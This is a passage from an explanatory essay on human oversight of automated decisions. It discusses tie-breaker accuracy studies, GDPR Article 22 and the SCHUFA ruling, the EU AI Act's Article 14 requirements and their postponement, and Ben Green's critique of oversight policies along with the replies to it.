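The method also needed between 28% and 44% fewer human judgments than the vote. Shared errors help explain why the method was still less accurate than the machine alone in all six tasks. The smallest gain was for rearrest, the only task in which people's answers resembled the machine's slightly more than they resembled one another's. The machine for that task was a formula based on age and number of past crimes, and people reading a short file probably gave weight to the same facts.

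An institution that could legally automate these tasks and cared only about accuracy would have no reason to use the tie-breaker. It is more useful to institutions that must have a person approve every decision, because it loses less accuracy than many other ways of doing so. However, the tests used old judgments. In a working office, the second person might know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and might guess which had given which answer.

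### What European law requires

European law often requires that a person be involved, whether or not this improves accuracy. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. These rights resemble the appeals and hearings that people valued in experiments.

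The word "solely" left a gap, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

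Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

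These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that awareness will not be enough. Most of their participants gave a wrong answer even though they had clear evidence that the AI was wrong and could override it with a click. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, which is much easier to check than whether their oversight catches its errors.

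### Ben Green's criticism and the reply

Ben Green, a scholar of public policy, made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and to blame the overseer when it fails. The Dutch officials who checked flagged childcare claims without knowing why the scores were high are a good example of the oversight he criticized.

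Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency went ahead.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) adds that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and pays less attention to whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Even a perfectly attentive judge would not resolve this concern if the defendant had no way to challenge the score.

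Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from bad design. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2024 that overseers can be effective if they have real power over the outcome, enough information about the case and the system, control over their own attention and the right intentions. The Colorado teams had much of this. They could ignore the score, they knew about the allegation, which the formula did not include, and their training had included examples of when a score would mislead. By contrast, the participants in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment had only the facts the model already used, and their changes made its forecasts slightly worse.

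The Colorado results are good evidence that a well-designed hybrid can improve on people working alone, but weaker evidence that the people there corrected the algorithm, since the comparison with an algorithm-only rule was simulated. The Wisconsin judge, who was free to ignore the score, made no better decisions with it. Good design makes success more likely, but an agency still has to measure the results.

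Green also asks for that measurement, so the two sides disagree mainly about what a government may do before it has the evidence. Waiting for it need not be very expensive. In Colorado, researchers hid the score for about half the families and then used records hospitals were already keeping.
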